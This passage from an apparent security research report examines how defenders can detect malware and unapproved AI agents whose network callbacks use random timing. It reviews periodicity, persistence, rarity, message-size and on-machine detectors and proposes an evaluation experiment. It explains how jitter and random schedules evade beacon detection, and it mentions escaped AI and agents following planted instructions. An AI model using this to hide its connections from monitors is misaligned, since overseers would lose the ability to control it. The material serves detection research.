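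Wide time bins can absorb small delays. Tzaban and colleagues argue that, with hourly counts, an operator must either be detected or delay contacts by more than an hour, which makes the botnet less effective. This argument works well for clock-tied schedules, but on a fixed-delay schedule small delays accumulate. If contacts come about every two hours and each interval has a standard deviation of ten minutes, the total drift over a week has a standard deviation of about 92 minutes, which is longer than one hourly bin.

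The artificial beacons in their experiments had constant intervals, so the experiments did not test the argument. They did test missing contacts, by deleting between none and 90 per cent of each beacon's queries. Averaged over those deletion rates, MORTON and BAYWATCH each detected about 70 per cent of the beacons, at a false-alarm rate of 14.4 per cent. Deleting contacts disrupts the timing less than delaying them, because the remaining contacts are still on schedule.

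If contacts come at fully independent random times, there is no period for any test to find.

### How common random timing is in malware

In 2014, Oprea and colleagues reported that four of 43 samples of backdoors used by APT1, an espionage group, had random timing. The other 39 contacted their servers periodically, with small variations. Because the samples are old and all came from one group, this count is weak evidence about other attackers or malware today.

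Larger counts exist for Cobalt Strike, a commercial tool that security testers use to simulate attacks and that criminals also use. By default, its beacons wait 60 seconds between contacts, with no jitter. For Microsoft's *Hunting for Cobalt Strike* (2022), analysts located the tool's servers through internet scans and read the beacons' settings. In this sample, 86 per cent had no jitter and 80 per cent used the default interval. Malta (2022), in *Cobalt Strike*, analysed settings from 3,949 servers that researchers had found the year before, and most also had no jitter.

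The average jitter in Microsoft's sample was 4 per cent, but few beacons were near that average. If 86 per cent had no jitter, the rest must have averaged nearly 30 per cent. Microsoft combines the average interval with the average jitter and suggests that analysts may see callbacks between 49.87 and 54.03 seconds apart. That range excludes the default of exactly 60 seconds, which most of the beacons used.

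These counts probably overstate how many attackers leave their timing regular. Hu (2022) published a collection of more than 128,000 beacons from over 24,000 servers in *Mining data from Cobalt Strike beacons*, and warned that it did not include properly hidden servers. Operators who hide a server may also be more likely to change its timing. The samples come from security testers as well as criminals, and Malta found some of the servers at addresses belonging to the US Department of Homeland Security.

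Cobalt Strike's jitter also varies the wait around a chosen interval, so a beacon that uses it still has an approximate period. The 14 per cent of beacons with jitter therefore cannot be counted as malware with fully random timing. These figures are four or five years old, and we don't know how common malware with fully random timing is now.

### An open problem since 2014

Oprea and colleagues wrote that detecting completely random C2 timing, without known malware samples, "remains an open problem to the community". They thought the gap mattered little at the time because attackers rarely used such timing. Later systems have made progress on parts of the problem, but each still needs either periodic timing or malware samples.

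Zhang and colleagues made periodicity detection more tolerant of noise by pooling traffic for each site, but their method still looks for a period. *Striking Back At Cobalt* presents a classifier that doesn't need one. It uses measurements of encrypted traffic to detect Cobalt Strike, even when the tool imitates a harmless service, and it also performed well on traffic from real attacks. But the classifier was trained on examples of Cobalt Strike, so these results don't show that it could detect an unfamiliar tool.

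Alageel and Maffeis (2025) argue in *Detecting APT Malware Command and Control over HTTP(S) Using Contextual Summaries* that beaconing alone is not enough to find espionage malware. Their system, EarlyCrow, instead examines the context of a connection, including the domain names a machine looks up, failed web requests, encryption settings and the user-agents in its requests.

Infrequent DNS lookups are one useful clue to espionage malware, and they don't depend on when the malware makes contact. The malware typically looks up its server's address once and keeps using it, whereas a person who opens a new page usually triggers more lookups. In about 95 per cent of the espionage samples, DNS packets made up no more than 19 per cent of the traffic. The corresponding limits were 38 per cent for legitimate traffic and 46 per cent for botnets.

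Alageel and Maffeis tested EarlyCrow on malware kept out of its training data. It had an F1 score of 93 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 0.74 per cent, so a defender may not need a sample of the exact malware involved. But they still trained it on other malware and did not report separate results for programs with random timing, so they have not solved the problem as Oprea and colleagues stated it. The false-alarm rate is also high for a large network. It would produce about 440 false alerts a day on the 59,000 rare destinations that Oprea and colleagues saw daily.

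### Persistence and rare destinations

A program that connects at random times may still contact the same destination day after day. *Exploiting Temporal Persistence to Detect Covert Botnet Channels* (Giroire, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2009) proposed using this persistence to find botnets. An Intel patent, *Method and system for detecting and reducing botnet activity* (Chandrashekar, Giroire and colleagues, 2011), describes a system that tracks connections to each address over set periods and scores the address by the number of periods in which a connection occurred.

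Suppose malware contacts a server at random times, four times a day on average. The chance of at least one contact on a given day is 1 − e⁻⁴, or 98 per cent, so the server would appear in the log on nearly all of 14 days. A site that an employee opened once from a search result would appear on only one. If the log were divided into one-hour windows instead of one-day windows, the same malware would appear in only about 15 per cent of them. An analyst who doesn't know how often a program makes contact can try several window sizes.

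Persistence has the same weakness as regularity, since email programs, updaters and news sites are persistent too. Requiring domains to be rare as well would remove most of them, but the two tests conflict if applied literally. Oprea and colleagues update their history of contacted domains at the end of each day, so a server that malware contacts for two weeks is new only on the first day. To measure its persistence, the analyst has to list domains that were rare when they first appeared and keep watching them.

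Rarity does not depend on timing, and neither do most of the other features that Oprea and colleagues used, such as the age of a domain or an unusual user-agent. Their system would still have had trouble detecting a randomly timed backdoor, because when it had no known malware to start from, it identified the first suspicious domains by their regular connections. It could flag the backdoor's server only later, through a link to a domain it had already flagged.

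Rarity is less useful for agents that do web research, because they routinely visit obscure sites. Persistence can help separate a site that the agent keeps returning to from one that it read once, but it can't identify an unsanctioned upload that happens only once.

### Message sizes and similar machines

A program that sends the same request at random times may still send the same number of bytes each time. Elastic's system used this regularity to detect Emotet despite its heavy jitter. *CoCoSpot* (2019) reports that a bot's C2 protocol identifies its family and seldom changes much during a botnet's lifetime. A defender who has analysed one member of the family may therefore recognise another whatever its timing.

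Uniform message sizes are weaker evidence when the program is unfamiliar, because an updater checking for new versions also sends nearly identical messages. Cobalt Strike's operators can make its traffic resemble that of a harmless service, so size is less reliable against the more careful ones. An AI agent's requests to a model may vary widely in size because they contain different documents and conversations, but idle heartbeats that repeat the same short checklist might not.

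Comparing several machines can also reveal a program that would go unnoticed on one. BotSniffer's group test detected bots with random waits because the infected machines acted together. Even without such coordination, Oprea and colleagues consider a rare domain more suspicious if several machines contact it, since most legitimate rare domains have only one visitor. Neither comparison is possible if an attacker infects only one machine.

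AI agents often behave alike for innocent reasons, since a company may install the same software for hundreds of employees. A more informative sign would be agents on unrelated tasks all starting to contact the same new site on the same day, as they might after reading the same planted instruction.

Analysts can also combine traffic across destinations instead of across machines. In one test, Tzaban and colleagues spread each artificial bot's queries at random over three to six site names, which made the queries for any one name look irregular. By combining each device's queries, MORTON detected 77 per cent of these bots at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, the same share as for bots that used one name. The combined queries still followed a regular schedule, however, and the method would not help without one.

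### Evidence on the machine itself

Software leaves traces on a computer even when its connections are randomly timed. Canale and Soulis point out that many agents list their tools in configuration files within the user's profile. These files show that an agent has been set up even when it is not running. Windows also keeps a history of programs it has run, and some agents have a setting that redirects their requests to another model service. Agent Detector reads all of these, and one scan takes about 154 milliseconds.

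Installation traces and configuration files can help find agents that connect at irregular times, because a scan doesn't have to coincide with a connection. But a short home-made script may have no installer or recognisable configuration, and the version of Agent Detector that Canale and Soulis evaluated did not read configuration files stored inside individual projects. Finding an agent also doesn't show where it has sent data, so an analyst still needs network records to identify a callback.

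*Whetstones* (2026) measures timing on the machine instead of the network. It computes the coefficient of variation (CoV) of the intervals between a process's events. The CoV was 0.31 for an adaptive malware agent, while harmless processes had a median of 2.28 and a fifth percentile of 1.51. *Whetstones* concludes that an agent has to act at regular intervals to be effective. One agent's behaviour can't establish that, and ordinary AI agents often work without a timer.

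Events at completely random times have a CoV of about 1, which is below the threshold of 1.5 that *Whetstones* uses. Ordinary software tends to act in bursts, so a process with random timing could still stand out because its activity is too even. Timing could therefore be useful even without a regular period, although nobody appears to have tested this on randomly timed agents. It would also produce false alarms. Nearly 5 per cent of the harmless processes fell below the threshold, which would mean about ten on a computer running 200.

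### Irregular agents and deliberately random ones

An AI agent's connections can be irregular because events trigger them, even if nobody is trying to hide anything. *Towards Traffic Modelling of Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that a single task can cause a series of calls to language models, with timing that depends on how the system coordinates its work. The paper studies the intervals between calls when agents work in sequence, around a central coordinator, or all in contact with one another.

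Agents that start at irregular times can still have recognisable timing within a task. Li and colleagues observed bursts of traffic near the start of each action an agent took. Waking the agent at a random moment would shift these bursts but would not necessarily change their pattern. On Moltbook, Lewis identified an automated account, Dominus, from the gaps between its comments. It posted a 601-character comment 0.43 seconds after another comment, a rate of about 1,400 characters a second. This is good evidence of automation even without a regular schedule, but it comes from the timing of posts, not connections, and does not show anyone's intentions.

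Deliberate randomisation, by contrast, requires someone, or the agent itself, to choose to vary the timing. There appears to be no published measurement of how often AI agents do this, possibly because defenders don't collect the data. A cybersecurity professional interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a report on detecting AI systems that have escaped human control, said security teams do not currently track whether an attack involves AI.

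The three experts interviewed about behaviour for the report all doubted that timing could be a main signal. Two expected a capable system to disguise it. The third thought there might be nothing to disguise, since an agent with no deadline could divide a large task into ordinary steps whose timing would look human. All three preferred evidence from an agent's output, such as work far more thorough than the task required. The report acknowledges that these judgements have not been tested empirically. The experts were also considering how to tell autonomous AI from AI under human direction, rather than whether a callback is approved.

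Sohail comes closest to testing this, using simulated traffic instead of real agents. One of the simulated agent patterns had added jitter. RITA gave a beacon score of zero to every pattern, including simulated malware on a strict schedule. Sohail explains that the one-minute malware runs produced too few connection records for RITA to score, and attributes the agents' zero scores to irregular timing. But one of the agent patterns was periodic and also scored zero. Since RITA scored regular and irregular traffic the same, the experiment can't show what effect the jitter had.

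An analyst would need to know what caused each connection to separate the two kinds of irregularity. Suppose an agent receives 40 messages in a day and makes 40 connections, 36 of them within ten seconds after a message. Those windows cover less than half a per cent of the day, so random timing would put about 0.2 of the 40 connections inside them. Messages clearly trigger most of this agent's connections. This test requires a record of the messages, which a flow log may not provide because a chat service can deliver many of them over one open connection.

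The four unexplained connections would be worth investigating, but they would not be evidence of concealment. The analyst may lack a record of what triggered them, such as a finished background task. Even a random delay in the agent's settings can be innocent, since administrators add such delays to ordinary scheduled jobs.

### An experiment that would bear on the question

Researchers could measure how much random timing hinders detection by running real agents on test machines for several weeks and recording their connections amid ordinary traffic from a working network. Tzaban and colleagues used a similar design with artificial beacons. Real agents would be a better test because they retry failed requests, keep connections open and respond to events.

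The researchers would give different groups of agents different schedules and record the cause of every connection:

| What starts the agents' contacts | What the group would help to measure |
| --- | --- |
| A heartbeat tied to the clock | Whether periodicity tests work on real agents |
| A heartbeat with a fixed delay | How much accumulating errors reduce detection |
| A heartbeat and outside events | Whether ordinary work hides the timer |
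| Outside events only | What a defender can detect without a timer |
| A random timer | What a defender can detect when the timing is random by design |

Each group would include both approved and unapproved agents, assigned at random. Otherwise a detector could score well by recognising a schedule that the unapproved agents happened to use. The network should also contain updaters, backup programs, monitoring tools, and counterparts that behave like the agents. Li and colleagues' recordings could supply examples of agents at work, but they cover separate tasks and not the weeks of waiting between them.

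The researchers should compare all the detectors at the same false-alarm rate. They would use separate harmless traffic to set each detector's threshold, then measure the share of unapproved agents it found. A rate of 1 per cent would allow comparison with MORTON, but a large company would need something closer to 0.01 per cent. To be 95 per cent confident that a detector's true rate was below 0.01 per cent, the researchers would need about 30,000 independent harmless cases, even if none of them raised a false alarm.

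The precision of the measured detection rate also depends on the number of agents tested. With 100 unapproved agents in a group, a measured rate of 50 per cent would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Testing the detectors on kinds of agent and task that were absent from their training data would show whether the results carried over to unfamiliar software.

The researchers would first run a detector that used only periodicity, then add persistence, rarity, message sizes and evidence from the machines, one at a time. If the periodicity detector did well on agents with random timers, that would suggest it was detecting something other than the agents' timers, such as an effect of how the researchers recorded the traffic. If the other evidence found randomly timed agents about as often as scheduled ones, random timing would make a defender's job only slightly harder. If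 it found them much less often, the problem Oprea and colleagues described would also apply to agents.

The experiment would not show how often deployed agents randomise their timing, because the researchers would choose the schedules. Measuring that would require logs that record what triggered each connection made by agents in ordinary use.
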